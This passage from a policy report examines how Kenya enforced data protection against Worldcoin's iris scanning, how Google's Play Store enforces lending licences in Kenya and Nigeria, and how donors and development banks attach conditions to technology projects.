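The judge later described the September 2022 email as "utter defiance" of the June directive. That seems harsh, since the 60 days had run out on 22 August. Collecting data in July 2023, after an order to stop, was a much clearer breach. Either way, detection was not the problem, and the regulator had got past the first two of the four steps described earlier. It then wrote letters for over a year and registered the company during that time, which could only have made the project look approved.

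The regulator had little to threaten the company with. Kenyan law caps a fine at 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1 percent of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. The company's lawyers had told the regulator in 2022 that the German arm had no revenue, which would make the maximum fine zero. Even the full 5 million would have been about 14 shillings for each person scanned.

The queues prompted the rest of the government to act. On 2 August 2023 it suspended the sign-ups, and the regulator and the communications authority published a joint warning. Parliament opened an inquiry. The regulator cancelled both registrations on 5 September. People Daily reports that investigators also found the company had enrolled minors. Police sent a file to prosecutors, who closed it without charges, according to Kagonye (2026), *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*.

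### The judgment of 5 May 2025

Five organisations, rather than people whose irises had been scanned, took the company to the High Court in August 2023: the Katiba Institute (which litigates on the constitution), the Law Society of Kenya, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, the International Commission of Jurists and the African Center for Open Governance.

The company argued that the organisations should have complained to the regulator first. Justice Roselyne Aburili rejected this because the Data Protection Act lets only the people whose data is at stake complain, so the organisations could only go to court. Kenya's 2010 constitution lets anyone sue in the public interest over a violation of rights. She also rejected an argument that the organisations had not properly served court papers on the foreign companies, whose Nairobi lawyers had been defending the case all along. The company's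 Kenyan marketing agent argued unsuccessfully that this kind of case could be brought only against public bodies.

She then found the data collection unlawful on three main grounds:

- **No adequate impact assessment.** The law requires a company to study the risks before it processes sensitive data on a large scale. Tools for Humanity had submitted an assessment in June 2022, but the regulator found it deficient and the judge agreed.
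- **Consent bought with tokens.** Consent must be free, specific and informed. The judge held that a cash-like reward put pressure on poor people who did not know their rights. She also found that staff had installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf.
- **Flawed registration.** The two Tools for Humanity companies had registered only as controllers, which decide how to use data. The Worldcoin Foundation, a sister company and the Kenyan agent had not registered at all.

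She added that the company had sent data abroad without showing that it would be safe there, and had used the Orb without the approval Kenya requires for communications equipment.

The reasoning on consent matters most for other cases but is also the most open to challenge. The court mostly inferred how people must have felt about the tokens, and a future defendant could argue that poor adults can decide for themselves what to sell. The finding that staff clicked "accept" for users is stronger, because nobody can consent to terms that someone else accepted. IAPP's *Worldcoin case a watershed moment for data protection in Kenya* adds that the privacy notice was in English, the first language of fewer than 4 percent of Kenyans.

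The judge prohibited further scanning in Kenya unless the company had an adequate assessment and did not buy consent with tokens. She gave the company seven days to delete the biometric data under the regulator's supervision. She awarded no damages, and each side paid its own costs.

### Checking that the data is gone

The deadline passed on 12 May 2025. The regulator confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, according to The Star's *Institute welcomes deletion of unlawful data by Worldcoin*. That was 260 days after the judgment. The company may have deleted the data long before the announcement, since the Data Protection Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told members of parliament in May 2025 that her office was working with it on the deletion.

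The regulator announced that the company "has deleted all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens", but did not explain how it knew. The Katiba Institute, which had led the case, praised the regulator for ensuring full compliance but did not describe any check either. Inspectors may have examined the servers or may have accepted a letter from the company's lawyers.

An inspection would have been difficult. CIPIT reports that the company kept the data on Amazon's servers in South Africa. The Kenyan regulator could have asked South Africa's Information Regulator for help, or asked for Amazon's records of what the company had erased, but neither would have covered copies held elsewhere. Since 2024 the company has also split iris codes into fragments stored on separate computers, and it argues that a fragment on its own is anonymous. By that definition, it could truthfully say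 that it holds no biometric data even if it could still recognise a Kenyan's iris.

The regulator could have used the Orb itself to check whether the company had deleted Kenyans' codes, because the Orb is designed to recognise people it has seen before. It could have sent 50 Kenyans who signed up in 2023, with their informed consent, to an Orb in another country. If the system accepted all of them as new, their codes were no longer in the database it searches. If the company had kept the codes of even 10 percent of Kenyan users, the chance of all 50 being accepted as new would have been about half a percent. The test would not find a backup or show whether the company had used the photographs to train its software, and the volunteers would have to ask for deletion again afterwards. But it would cost only a few plane tickets, and the company could not easily fake the result unless it knew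 who the volunteers were.

The delay also meant the company lost less by obeying the order. In the summer of 2023, Kenyan sign-ups were a quarter of the project's users. By May 2025 the company had verified about 12 million people, and the 350,000 Kenyans were about 3 percent of them.

### Orders in Spain, Hong Kong and Brazil

In March 2024, when about 400,000 people in Spain had reportedly signed up, the Spanish data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting data for up to three months and to block what it already had. European law allows such urgent orders before an investigation is complete. Within days a Spanish court refused to lift the order, and the company later agreed to stay out of Spain for the rest of the year. The data protection authority in Bavaria, where the company has its European base, ran the main investigation. In December 2024 it ordered the company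 to offer proper deletion and to erase some of the older data, and the company appealed. In Europe a company can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover for a serious breach, whichever is higher, while the Kenyan formula uses whichever figure is lower.

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner carried out the most thorough investigation. Her staff made ten undercover visits to sign-up sites, then entered six of them with court warrants in January 2024. They found that the company had scanned 8,302 people and could keep images for up to ten years to train its software. In May she ordered it to stop scanning in Hong Kong. The company's operation there was small, and the regulator could visit every site.

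Brazil's order is the closest to the Kenyan judgment on consent. In January 2025, about ten weeks after the company launched there, the data protection authority banned it from paying people for iris scans because payment could distort their decision. The authority later set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day the company disobeyed. Unlike fines in Kenya, which are capped, a daily fine keeps growing until the company complies.

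In all three places the regulator stopped the company without waiting for campaigners to sue. Kenya's government eventually did the same, and its suspension halted the scans 21 months before the judgment. The Kenyan court added a public finding that the collection had been illegal and an order to delete the data.

### Why Kenya succeeded and Johannesburg failed

Vumacam brought the Johannesburg case and chose a question on which it was very unlikely to lose, whether a roads agency must process permit applications. The Right2Know Campaign joined late, as a friend of the court, and had to argue about privacy in a case about camera poles. In Nairobi the campaigners chose the question, and they had the regulator's support and more than a year of letters as evidence. A South African group could still bring a case like Katiba's, since South Africa's constitution also allows suits in the public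 interest.

The type of permission each company needed mattered as much. The wayleave covered work beside a road, whereas Worldcoin had to register as a user of personal data, and the law attached duties to that registration which a court could enforce. The regulator granted registration too easily for it to keep the company out, but the government could cancel it and the judge had a simple breach to find.

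Worldcoin also had more to lose abroad than Vumacam. During the Kenyan case, it was trying to persuade regulators in Europe, Asia and Latin America that it took privacy seriously, and it depended on investors in the United States. Ignoring a deletion order in Nairobi would have given them all a reason to doubt it. Vumacam's customers are mostly South African security companies and police forces, who want more cameras. It has some reputation to protect, as its public refusal to use face recognition suggests, but losing the approval of privacy groups would do it very little harm.

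Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. The missing legal power is probably the main reason Johannesburg's agency lost, while reputation better explains why Worldcoin eventually obeyed. Neither would help much against a Nairobi gym that scans its members' faces on a cheap device, because foreign regulators wouldn't notice it and five national organisations wouldn't spend 20 months in court over it.

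## Licences enforced by app stores: automated lending

Kenya and Nigeria have hundreds of phone lenders, too many for local inspectors to visit, and most are too small for a foreign regulator to notice. But most need Google's Play Store to find customers. Since early 2023, Google has listed lending apps in both countries only if the lender can show a local licence or approval.

### How phone lenders decide and collect

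A borrower installs the app, enters an identity number and lets it read data on the phone. Software compares that data with the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely the applicant is to repay, then approves or refuses the loan within minutes. Lenders typically start with a small sum and raise the limit after each repayment. By May 2026 Kenya's licensed lenders had made 8.3 million loans worth 150 billion shillings, according to Mwanaspoti's *Complaints about digital lenders jump five times* (2026). The average loan was about 18,000 shillings ($140).

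A debt of $140 is not worth a lawsuit, and the borrower has pledged no collateral. Many lenders therefore pressured borrowers through their friends and relatives. The app copied the phone's contact list or call log, and if the borrower fell behind, collectors messaged the people on it.

Suppose a lender advances 10,000 shillings for a month, charges 1,500, and recovers nothing from those who default. If 20 borrowers in 100 default, it loses 80,000 shillings on the hundred loans. If fear of being exposed to their contacts cuts defaults to 10, it makes 35,000. A lender with no other means of collecting therefore has a strong reason to want borrowers' contact lists.

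*The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) reproduces a message telling a borrower's contacts that he was a criminal on the run and "declared wanted". The contacts had never borrowed anything or agreed to share their numbers. The paper also cites reports of suicides in India, Pakistan and the Philippines. In Kenya, more than 3,000 people joined a Facebook group for victims of loan apps, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Kenya’s Unsecured Lending Space*.

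Fines alone did little. In August 2021 Nigeria's IT agency, which then handled data protection, fined the lender Soko Loan 10 million naira for abusing borrowers' data. The app had a million downloads when another Nigerian agency raided the company's office the following March, according to Semafor's *Google is Africa’s fintech loan regulator*.

### The licences

Kenya's parliament put digital lenders under the central bank in 2021, and regulations followed in March 2022. A lender must hold a licence, pay an annual fee and certify every year that it complies. Kenya Law's *The Central Bank of Kenya (Digital Credit Providers) Regulations* also require the bank to publish a list of all licensed lenders by 31 March each year. When the six-month application window closed, 288 lenders had applied and the bank had licensed 10. It told lenders that had not applied to "cease and desist", according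 to Central Banking's *Central Bank of Kenya orders digital credit firms to ‘cease and desist’*.

In Nigeria, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), which oversees consumer protection in every industry, regulates loan apps. In August 2022 it ordered Google to remove certain loan apps and told technology companies to stop serving unapproved lenders (Templars, *The FCCPC Guidelines on Digital Lending*, 2022). It then introduced an interim registration scheme. Stronger regulations took effect in July 2025. They require lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay, and they set fines of up to 100 million naira (about $70,000) or 1 percent of turnover (Usim, *Instant loans shrink as new FCCPC rules tighten lending*, 2026). Nairametrics' *FCCPC grants full approval to 48 more loan app companies* (2026) gives the turnover figure as 19 percent, probably a misprint.

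### What Google checks

Google's *Financial Services* policy sets extra conditions for personal loan apps in eight countries, including India, Indonesia, Pakistan and the Philippines. In Kenya, the lender must submit its licence, and Google accepts only companies listed in the central bank's online directory. In Nigeria, the lender must submit an approval letter that Google can verify. Google must also be able to connect the licence to the account that publishes the app, so that someone else can't use a licensed company's name.

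Pakistan's Securities and Exchange Commission (SECP, 2023) announced a "whitelist" of approved apps for Google to check before listing an app. India later adopted the model, and Google gave lenders there until 28 January 2026 to get onto the Reserve Bank of India's public list.

A lender missing from the list of licensed lenders loses its main route to customers. Semafor put Android's share of African smartphones at 83 percent or more, and most Android users there look for apps on Google Play. The regulator needs no inspectors, judge or bailiff for this step. In the earlier worked example, a firm that broke the rules had a 1.5 percent chance of paying a fine. At that rate, even Nigeria's 100 million naira fine would cost a lender only 1.5 million naira (about $1,000) on average.

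Google's own rules also ban loans that borrowers must repay in full within 60 days, and forbid loan apps from requesting access to contacts, photos, precise location and some other data.

### Removals, licences and complaints

Google's licence rule took effect in Kenya and Nigeria on 31 January 2023. By late March, Google had removed hundreds of loan apps in Kenya, around 500 by one count, according to CapeTowner (2023), which cites the news site TechCrunch. In Nigeria, Nairametrics (2023) reported 173 approved lenders when registration closed that month, 54 of them only conditionally. The lists have grown a good deal since:

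| Date | Kenya: licensed lenders | Nigeria: approved lenders |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 10, from 288 applications | Registration had just begun |
| January–February 2023 | 22 | About 110 |
| Mid-2025 | 153 | No comparable figure |
| January 2026 | No comparable figure | 457 with full approval |
| July 2026 | 252, from more than 800 applications | Disputed |

The latest Kenyan figures come from the Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). In June 2026 Nairametrics reported that Nigeria's list had reached 505, with another 112 apps on a watchlist and 54 removed from Google Play. The FCCPC denied approving any new lenders, because a court had suspended its 2025 regulations on 15 April (Fabunmi, 2026, *FCCPC denies expanding Nigeria’s licensed loan App list*). The January count of 457 is therefore safer to use.

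That suspension exposed a weakness in the mechanism, because Google requires an approval letter and a new lender that needed one between April and July presumably could not enter the store. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that on 20 July a judge upheld the regulations and the FCCPC resumed enforcement, and that the trade association that had brought the case appealed within days.

Kenya's competition authority received 355 complaints about digital lenders in the year to June 2025, up from 67 the year before, according to Mwanaspoti. An earlier Mwanaspoti report, *Cash-thirsty Kenyans tap 5.5m loans from digital lenders* (2025), attributed 29.5 percent of the previous year's 668 complaints to digital lenders, or about 197, so the number may have less than doubled. The rise doesn't show that lenders behave worse, because lending also grew and more borrowers may have learned where to complain.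 But the complaints do show that licensing has not eliminated the problem.

Kenya's data protection authority has also fined lenders. In September 2023 it fined Mulla Pride, which ran two loan apps, 2.975 million shillings (about $20,000) for misusing people's contact details.

### Apps outside the store

Android users can install an app from a file, called an APK, that they download from a website or receive in a message. In 2023 the FCCPC found that two lenders, Getloan and Camelloan, each offered one version on Google Play and another as an APK. The Play versions obeyed the data rules, according to Prime Business Africa's *FCCPC Takes Down Approved Loan Apps List* (2023). While it investigated, the FCCPC took down its public list of approved loan apps to clean it up, so borrowers could not use the list to check whether an app was approved.

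On 2 August 2023 the FCCPC ordered Google to remove 18 more apps and said it would ask why unapproved apps were in the store (FCCPC's *Registration of Digital Money Lenders* (2023)). The 18 included both "Swiftcash" and "Swiftkash", which could be one lender using two names or a lender and a copycat. Borrowers would struggle to tell. Nigeria's approved lenders run more than 1,000 apps, and Kenya's register lists companies but not their apps, so a lender can launch an app under a new name without leaving the register. The simplest answer is Pakistan's limit of one app per company.

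Nobody has published a count of borrowers who use APKs, but Nairametrics reports that many Nigerian lenders kept lending through them after Google removed their apps from its store. These lenders must persuade strangers to follow a link and dismiss Android's security warnings, so they probably lose many customers. Those who do install the app are likely to be the most desperate borrowers, and Google's ban on reading contacts does not cover apps outside its store. In 2025 Google announced that it would require identity checks for developers who distribute apps outside the store, starting with four countries, none of them in Africa. The checks would let a regulator identify the developer, but the developer would not need a lending licence to pass them.

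Kenya's licensed lenders also lend without an app, through short codes that customers dial on any phone, and Google has no control over those codes.

### Licensed lenders that break the rules

Akanji and colleagues collected 435 loan apps, most of them approved, from five countries in July 2025. They used language models to turn each country's rules into a list of forbidden data requests, then checked the results by hand. Every Android app contains a manifest, a file that declares which data the app may ask for, so the researchers could compare each manifest with the relevant list.

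In Kenya, 13 of the 32 approved apps the researchers analysed broke national rules and 15 broke Google's. In Nigeria, 92 of 189 broke national rules and 69 broke Google's. Across all five countries combined, more than 40 percent of approved apps broke national rules, and more than 40 percent broke Google's. An app that requests data may not collect it, but when the researchers ran 148 suspect apps, 37 sent out sensitive data, mostly location, before the user registered. The researchers couldn't complete loan applications, which would have needed real identities, so they probably missed apps that collect data later.

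Some lenders exploit gaps between Google's rules and national ones. Nigeria forbids lenders to read call logs, but Google's list of prohibited permissions for loan apps omits them. Among the Nigerian apps that complied with Google's list but broke national rules, 23 asked for access to call logs. A call log shows whom a borrower talks to most, so it may be more useful to a debt collector than the contact list.

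Google removed 93 apps after the three academics reported them, more than the 54 removals Nairametrics counted in Nigeria. The academics used a program that reads app manifests. Google could run the same check on every app before listing it, and regulators could run it before issuing a licence. Neither seems to have done so consistently.

An app's manifest doesn't show what a lender charges or how it treats people on the phone. Kenya's competition authority found that a licensed lender had inflated a debt of 177,720 shillings to 500,000. Chapeo Capital, also licensed, was still pressing borrowers' contacts to get debts repaid in 2025. That year the data protection authority asked the central bank to revoke two lenders' licences. Revocation would be a far heavier penalty than a fine, because Google accepts only lenders in the directory and the lender would also lose its place in the store.

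### Lenders shut out, and Google's discretion

Google's rule took effect when Kenya had licensed 22 lenders and nearly 300 others were waiting for licences. Google gave applicants an extra 45 days in the store, but the central bank was licensing an average of 11 companies every two to three months, according to TechCabal. At that pace, the backlog of 278 applications from September 2022 would have taken about five years to clear. Ali Hussein, who chaired Kenya's fintech association, told Semafor that Google should have kept applicants in the store unless the bank rejected them.

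His proposal was fair to honest applicants, but it would have let any lender stay in the store by filing a form and then delaying. The central bank says most of the roughly 550 applicants still waiting in 2026 have yet to submit all their documents. Letting lenders stay only once their applications are complete, and giving the bank a fixed deadline to decide, would protect diligent lenders without rewarding those that delay. Kenya is also introducing a capital requirement of 20 million shillings (about $155,000), which will exclude small lenders even if they treat borrowers well. The industry association wants 50 million, arguing that many licences go to "briefcase outfits" that do no business. Its larger members would also gain from having fewer competitors.

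Google decides which countries get a licence rule, what proof to accept and how long to wait. TechCabal observed in 2023 that Google treated Nigeria's interim scheme as full regulatory approval. Google's 60-day minimum can exclude a loan that local law allows. A Kenyan lender can challenge the central bank in a Kenyan court, but Google is a foreign company applying its own terms. Semafor pointed out that the licence rule protects Google from blame when borrowers complain.

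Governments can also use lists of licensed apps for censorship. In 2017 Apple removed apps that bypass internet censorship from its Chinese store because they lacked a government licence. A store that relies on local regulators has no simple way to enforce Kenya's rule on lenders but not China's rule on censorship, other than judging each law itself.

### Did the store or the regulator make the difference?

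No published study appears to separate the effect of Google's licence rule from the effect of the government's own licensing requirement. In September 2022, Kenya's central bank ordered lenders that had not applied for a licence to stop, yet Google still removed hundreds of apps early the next year. This suggests that the order alone had not stopped all of these lenders, though some of the removed apps belonged to applicants who could lawfully continue. Surveys of borrowers before and after can't separate the two effects, because the two requirements came within months of each other.

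The closest evidence concerns a data rule in India. On 1 January 2019 Google stopped a large Indian lender's Android app from reading call records, while its iPhone customers were unaffected. *When Privacy Protects but Excludes* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups. Applications from Android users rose by about 26 percent, which suggests that people had been avoiding the app to protect their privacy. The lender's approval rate for Android users fell by 16 to 18 percentage points. Default rates hardly changed, because the lender rejected people it would previously have approved based on the social ties shown in their call records.

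Poorer, younger and first-time borrowers lost the most. Applicants whom the lender rejected after the change were still about 2 percentage points less likely to have any formal credit four years later. In the researchers' model, borrowers gained slightly overall and the lender's profits fell by 15 percent. This is good evidence that a store on its own can change a lender's behaviour, but it comes from one lender and is weak evidence of how a licence check affects lenders that were dishonest from the start.

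Researchers could test the licence rule by comparing Kenya with a neighbour that licenses lenders but is not on Google's list. Uganda would be a reasonable candidate because in 2023 it had a regulator for such lenders but no Google rule.

### Which other AI services could stores control?

Enforcing licences through app stores works best when a deployer has to use one store to reach the public. It could work for an app that offers medical diagnoses or therapy by chatbot, if a health ministry kept a list of approved providers. It works less well if people can use the same chatbot in a browser. A security firm that buys face recognition for its own guards doesn't need an app store, nor does a militia with a downloaded model.

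Other gatekeepers could apply the same test. Vumacam already rents its Johannesburg video only to security companies registered with their regulator. A supplier of hosted AI models could ask a Kenyan lender for its entry in the central bank's directory before letting it score borrowers. Payment companies may be the best placed, since even a lender that distributes its app by text message has to pay out loans and collect repayments. In Kenya, most of that money moves through one service, M-Pesa. Nigeria's FCCPC barred payment companies from serving lenders it had struck off in July 2023, but it has published little about how well they complied.

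A gatekeeper such as an app store also needs a rule it can check without investigating. It can check whether a company is on the central bank's list, or whether an app asks for access to contacts. It can't tell without investigating whether a lender treats borrowers fairly. Nor can it tell whether a face recognition system makes too many mistakes, unless a regulator has set a limit and someone has measured the errors. With a list, the regulator makes these judgements, and must make them well and keep the list current. If an official sells approvals, the store will enforce the list just as efficiently.

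## Conditions set by donors and development lenders

Google can make phone lenders prove they are licensed because the lenders need its app store. Donors and development banks have similar power over companies that need their money. They can write rules into a contract, including rules that are not in local law, and stop paying if the company breaks them.

### How money carries rules to a company

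In the simplest arrangement, an aid agency gives a company a grant or buys a service from it. The contract lists the company's duties. The agency reads the company's reports, may send auditors and can stop the payments.

A development bank more often lends to a government, which then hires the company. The bank has no contract with the company, so it writes conditions into the loan and relies on the government to pass them on. The World Bank can also bar a firm from contracts it finances for fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstruction, and four other development banks generally enforce the same ban. These grounds don't cover a contractor that bills honestly but misuses a database of faces.

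Development finance institutions, which are state-backed investors, also buy shares in private companies. In 2018 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private business, joined a funding round for Branch, which lends by phone in Kenya and Nigeria. A shareholder can ask for information and sometimes a board seat.

A funder loses leverage as it pays out the money. If a lender agrees to lend a security company $5 million in five equal yearly payments, it can still withhold $4 million after the first payment but only $1 million after the fourth. Once it has paid everything, it can demand early repayment, but it may need a local court to collect.

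### The IFC's standards, clause by clause

Companies financed by the IFC must meet its eight Performance Standards, whose current version dates from 2012. The table applies the standards to a hypothetical security company that wants an IFC loan to add face recognition to its cameras.

| Standard | What it requires | What the security company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | Identify social and environmental risks, plan for them, consult the people affected and handle their complaints | Assess the harm from false matches and give the public a way to complain |
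| 2. Labour | Fair terms, safe conditions and a complaints procedure for workers | Treat its guards and control-room staff properly |
| 4. Community safety and security | Make reasonable inquiries into guards' past abuses, train them, permit only defensive and proportionate force, and look into allegations | Vet and train the guards who respond to a match |
| 3 and 5 to 8. Pollution, resettlement, wildlife, Indigenous peoples and cultural heritage | Avoid or limit damage in each area | Very little, unless it builds something large |

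The clause on guards is stricter than the law that applies to many security companies, but no standard deals specifically with personal data or automated decisions. The first standard is broad enough to cover false matches if the IFC's specialist thinks to ask about them, though it sets no maximum error rate and no limit on how long the company may keep facial data.

IFC staff review a company before lending to it and write an action plan with deadlines into the loan agreement. The company then reports to the IFC, usually once a year. If the company breaks the terms, the IFC first tries to bring it back into compliance and uses legal remedies only if that fails, much as Braithwaite recommends for regulators.

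People harmed by an IFC-financed project can complain to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which investigates the IFC's conduct but not the company's, and can't order compensation. Indian fishing communities sued the IFC in an American court over a coal power plant that it had helped finance with $450 million. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the IFC did not have absolute immunity from lawsuits. Lower courts then dismissed the case because the conduct at issue had happened mainly in India.

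When the IFC sells its shares in a company, it can no longer press for changes as a shareholder, and it can lose its influence altogether. It first invested in Bridge International Academies, a chain of cheap private schools, in 2014 and sold its stake in 2022, while the complaints office was still examining allegations that included child sexual abuse.

### Nigeria's identity loan

A loan condition can also bind companies that never receive any of the money. In February 2020 the World Bank approved $115 million to help Nigeria issue digital identity numbers. The French Development Agency committed $100 million and the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lender, $215 million. Private firms do some of the enrolment, and banks and phone companies check their customers against the resulting database.

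Nigeria had to meet three conditions before it could draw the full $430 million for its digital identity project (Nairametrics (2024)). One was a data protection law. The project's coordinator said in 2022 that his team could not work on some parts of the identity system until parliament passed it (Biometric Update's *Data security rules needed for Nepalese digital ID, Nigeria's World Bank funding*). That year Nigeria created a data protection bureau, partly to build trust in the project (Global CBPR Forum's *Nigeria LOI Annex 1*). Nigeria passed the law in June 2023, and the World Bank accepted that it met the condition (Akintaro (2023), in *ID4D project*). The last condition, an amendment to the law governing the identity agency, was still pending in December 2024, when the Bank proposed extending the project by two years (Nairametrics' *World Bank increases NIN target to 180 million* (2024)).

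The conditions were probably not the only cause of the project's delays. The financing took effect 22 months after approval, according to the World Bank's *Nigeria Digital Identification for Development Project*. By April 2024 Nigeria had received $45.5 million, about a tenth of the total (Ripples Nigeria's *Amid NIN data breach concerns, World Bank disburses $45.5m*). It missed its target of enrolling 148 million people by June 2024. The French and European lenders threatened to cancel their share of the financing if the World Bank stopped running the project.

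The new law covers private companies nationwide, and in August 2024 the regulator used it to fine Fidelity Bank 555.8 million naira (about $350,000). Yet that same summer Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights group, reported that a website was selling people's identity records for 100 naira (a few cents) each. It was far easier for the World Bank to check whether Nigeria had a law than whether people obeyed it.

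### Drone rules in Rwanda and Malawi

In 2016 Rwanda hired Zipline, an American company, to fly blood to rural hospitals by drone. Rwanda's aviation authority wrote drone regulations the same year. No existing model suited such flights, so the authority worked with Zipline, the UN's aviation agency and the World Economic Forum, according to The New Times' *Five years later, Rwandan government, Zipline International have created instant logistics*.

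Rwanda later overhauled the rules to make them "performance-based", so that they set safety requirements without prescribing equipment (World Economic Forum's *Revamping drone regulations for innovation and safety*). An ordinary rule might require the pilot to keep the drone in sight, which would forbid a flight to a hospital 50 kilometres away. A performance-based rule might require the operator to prove that a failing drone is very unlikely to hurt anyone, and let the operator choose between a parachute and a spare motor. Tanzania's regulator used Rwanda's rules as a model, according to the World Economic Forum's *What the world can learn from Rwanda's approach to drones*.

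The flights have worked well. In a 2022 study of 12,733 blood orders in *The Lancet Global Health*, Nisingizwe and colleagues found that drones took about 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes less than the estimated time by road, and that about seven fewer units of blood expired each month. By its own count, Zipline has made 1.8 million deliveries worldwide with no safety incidents.

This close arrangement is risky because the operator helped write the rules it has to obey, and the regulator needs the operator's data to check compliance. Zipline now runs virtually all of Rwanda's pharmaceutical supply, with a drone leaving every 50 seconds on average, according to Michigan Public's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026). The government would find it hard to ground the company over a minor breach, because hospitals would soon run short of medicine.

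Malawi kept more distance from the companies. In December 2016 its government and the UN children's agency announced a test zone for humanitarian drones, planned with the aviation department under the country's new drone rules (UNICEF's *The First Humanitarian Drone Testing Corridor in Africa* (2016)). The zone opened in June 2017. sUAS News' *Call for applications* (2017) sets out the terms:

- UNICEF and the aviation authority both vet every test.
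- UNICEF screens out companies with military ties.
- Drones stay within 40 kilometres of Kasungu Aerodrome and below 400 metres, but may fly beyond the pilot's sight.
- Companies share their data openly and design for use on a large scale.
- Companies pay their own costs, and UNICEF asks them to teach local engineers and entrepreneurs for a week or two.

The call specifies no penalty, but either partner could refuse a test. The companies accepted UNICEF's terms without payment because they wanted somewhere to make long flights, which few countries then allowed. The open-data rule let Malawi's government learn from every test, though aerial photographs that help flood planners can also help a thief or an armed group. The screening rule kept out companies with military ties, but it could not stop a company from selling to an army after leaving.

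### American money for Zipline

In November 2025 the US State Department awarded Zipline up to $150 million over three years to build distribution centres in Rwanda, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. The department releases the money only when a government signs an expansion contract and commits to paying for deliveries (Zipline, 2025). The five governments would pay up to $400 million in fees, about 73 percent of the combined total of grant and fees. *State Dept grants $150M to Zipline to triple African drone operations* (Igoe, 2025) reports that the company operates at cost in Africa and would have had to charge governments more without the grant.

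Rwanda signed first, in February 2026 (Zipline, 2026), which triggered the release of American money, according to TechCabal's *US-backed Zipline partners with Rwanda for drone delivery of medicines*. In September, Côte d'Ivoire's cabinet approved ten centres. The American grant covers construction, and the state pays for the service (Oeil d'Afrique, *Drones médicaux en Côte d’Ivoire*, 2026). The country previously had one centre, and the contract runs for eight years (Whitehead, *Côte d'Ivoire Signs Eight-Year Zipline Expansion*, 2026).

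These terms give a government a reason to sign, but a government that signs may still fail to pay. In April 2025 Ghana asked Zipline to take over deliveries that American cuts had disrupted, and the company said this would not add "a cedi to government spending" (Zipline (2025)). By November the government owed it 175 million cedis, about $16 million. Zipline suspended three of its six Ghanaian centres from 25 November, the day the US government announced the award (News Ghana's *Zipline Suspends Three Ghana Centres Over Unpaid Government Debt*). The 2026 budget set aside 20 million cedis, according to MyJoyOnline. At that rate, clearing the debt would take almost nine years. It was still unsettled in March 2026 (Launch Base Africa's *Zipline chases US scale* (2026)).

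The published terms deal with payment and coverage. Zipline said it had agreed "metrics for success" but did not list them, and its announcement contains no condition on patients' data. Each country's aviation and health authorities therefore have to supply those protections. That is reasonable in Rwanda, where the aviation authority has ten years of experience with the company, but a country starting its first drone service would need more help from the funder.

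### European money for surveillance

The EU created its Emergency Trust Fund for Africa in 2015, mainly to reduce irregular migration. The fund's programmes covered 26 countries, and some paid for biometric databases or border surveillance. In 2021 six civil society groups, including Privacy International and Access Now, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. They said one project had given Niger surveillance drones, cameras, software, a wiretapping centre and a device for identifying nearby phones while the government was cracking down on activists.

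The European Commission, which managed the fund, replied that no rule required it to assess the effect on human rights before approving a project. Its experts reviewed each proposal, and it could suspend the money if a government committed abuses. It also said it could not make partner countries adopt EU-standard law first, and that it had no mandate to monitor how they used the tools after a project ended (European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*).

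The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, was not persuaded. Her staff reviewed 20 of the fund's actions, and the documents for only three clearly identified a concrete risk to human rights and proposed a way to reduce it. Most of the risk sections were about logistics. The committee that approved projects might have only five working days to read a proposal, and she found no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in the countries concerned. She pointed out that suspending funds happens only after the harm, and that it apparently would not work at all for transfers of technology.

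O'Reilly's decision of November 2022 concluded that the Commission could not show that it had a coherent way of assessing the risks. It did not settle whether Niger should have received the equipment or whether anyone had misused it. Privacy International's summary, *EU Watchdog Finds Commission Failed to Protect Human Rights*, is somewhat stronger than the decision. O'Reilly suggested that future trust fund projects include a separate human rights assessment, but she had no power to enforce this.

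The Commission's claim that it could not demand better law first is a weak general defence of donors. While it was answering the complaint, Nigeria's identity project, whose largest funder was the EU's own investment bank, was waiting for a data protection law. Eight months after the decision, soldiers overthrew Niger's president. The EU suspended its security cooperation but had no practical way to recover equipment the state already held. Funders would face the same difficulty with a camera network that a private company kept operating after the grant ended.

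### Whether conditions change behaviour

Most of the research concerns governments. In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), Dollar and Svensson examined 272 reform programmes supported by World Bank loans. About a third had failed. A few facts about domestic politics, such as whether the government was elected and how long it had been in power, predicted the outcome about 75 percent of the time. The number of conditions and the staff time the Bank devoted to a programme made no measurable difference. Svensson's later finding that donors tended to pay out what they had committed however the recipient performed helps explain why. In the earlier formula, this means the chance of a penalty was close to zero.

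Rewards for results that a country has already achieved have done better. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, the American aid agency, offers large grants only to countries that pass its scorecard. Johnson and Zajonc (2006), in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?*, found that countries that could qualify improved on 25 percent more indicators after the agency's creation than similar countries that could not. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2012) looked only at corruption and found a strong effect just after the announcement, which faded as governments grew less sure when the money would come and how much they would get.

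*Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (Carnegie and Marinov 2017) uses the rotating chair of the EU Council to estimate the effects of aid. EU members take turns chairing the Council, which helps set the budget, and former colonies receive more aid when their former coloniser is in the chair. The rotation doesn't depend on how the former colony behaves, so it works rather like a lottery. Extra aid improved human rights and democracy scores, but the gains faded soon after the extra aid did. Carnegie and Marinov attribute the gains to the conditions that come with European aid. That is plausible, but the design isolates the effect of aid, not of any particular condition.

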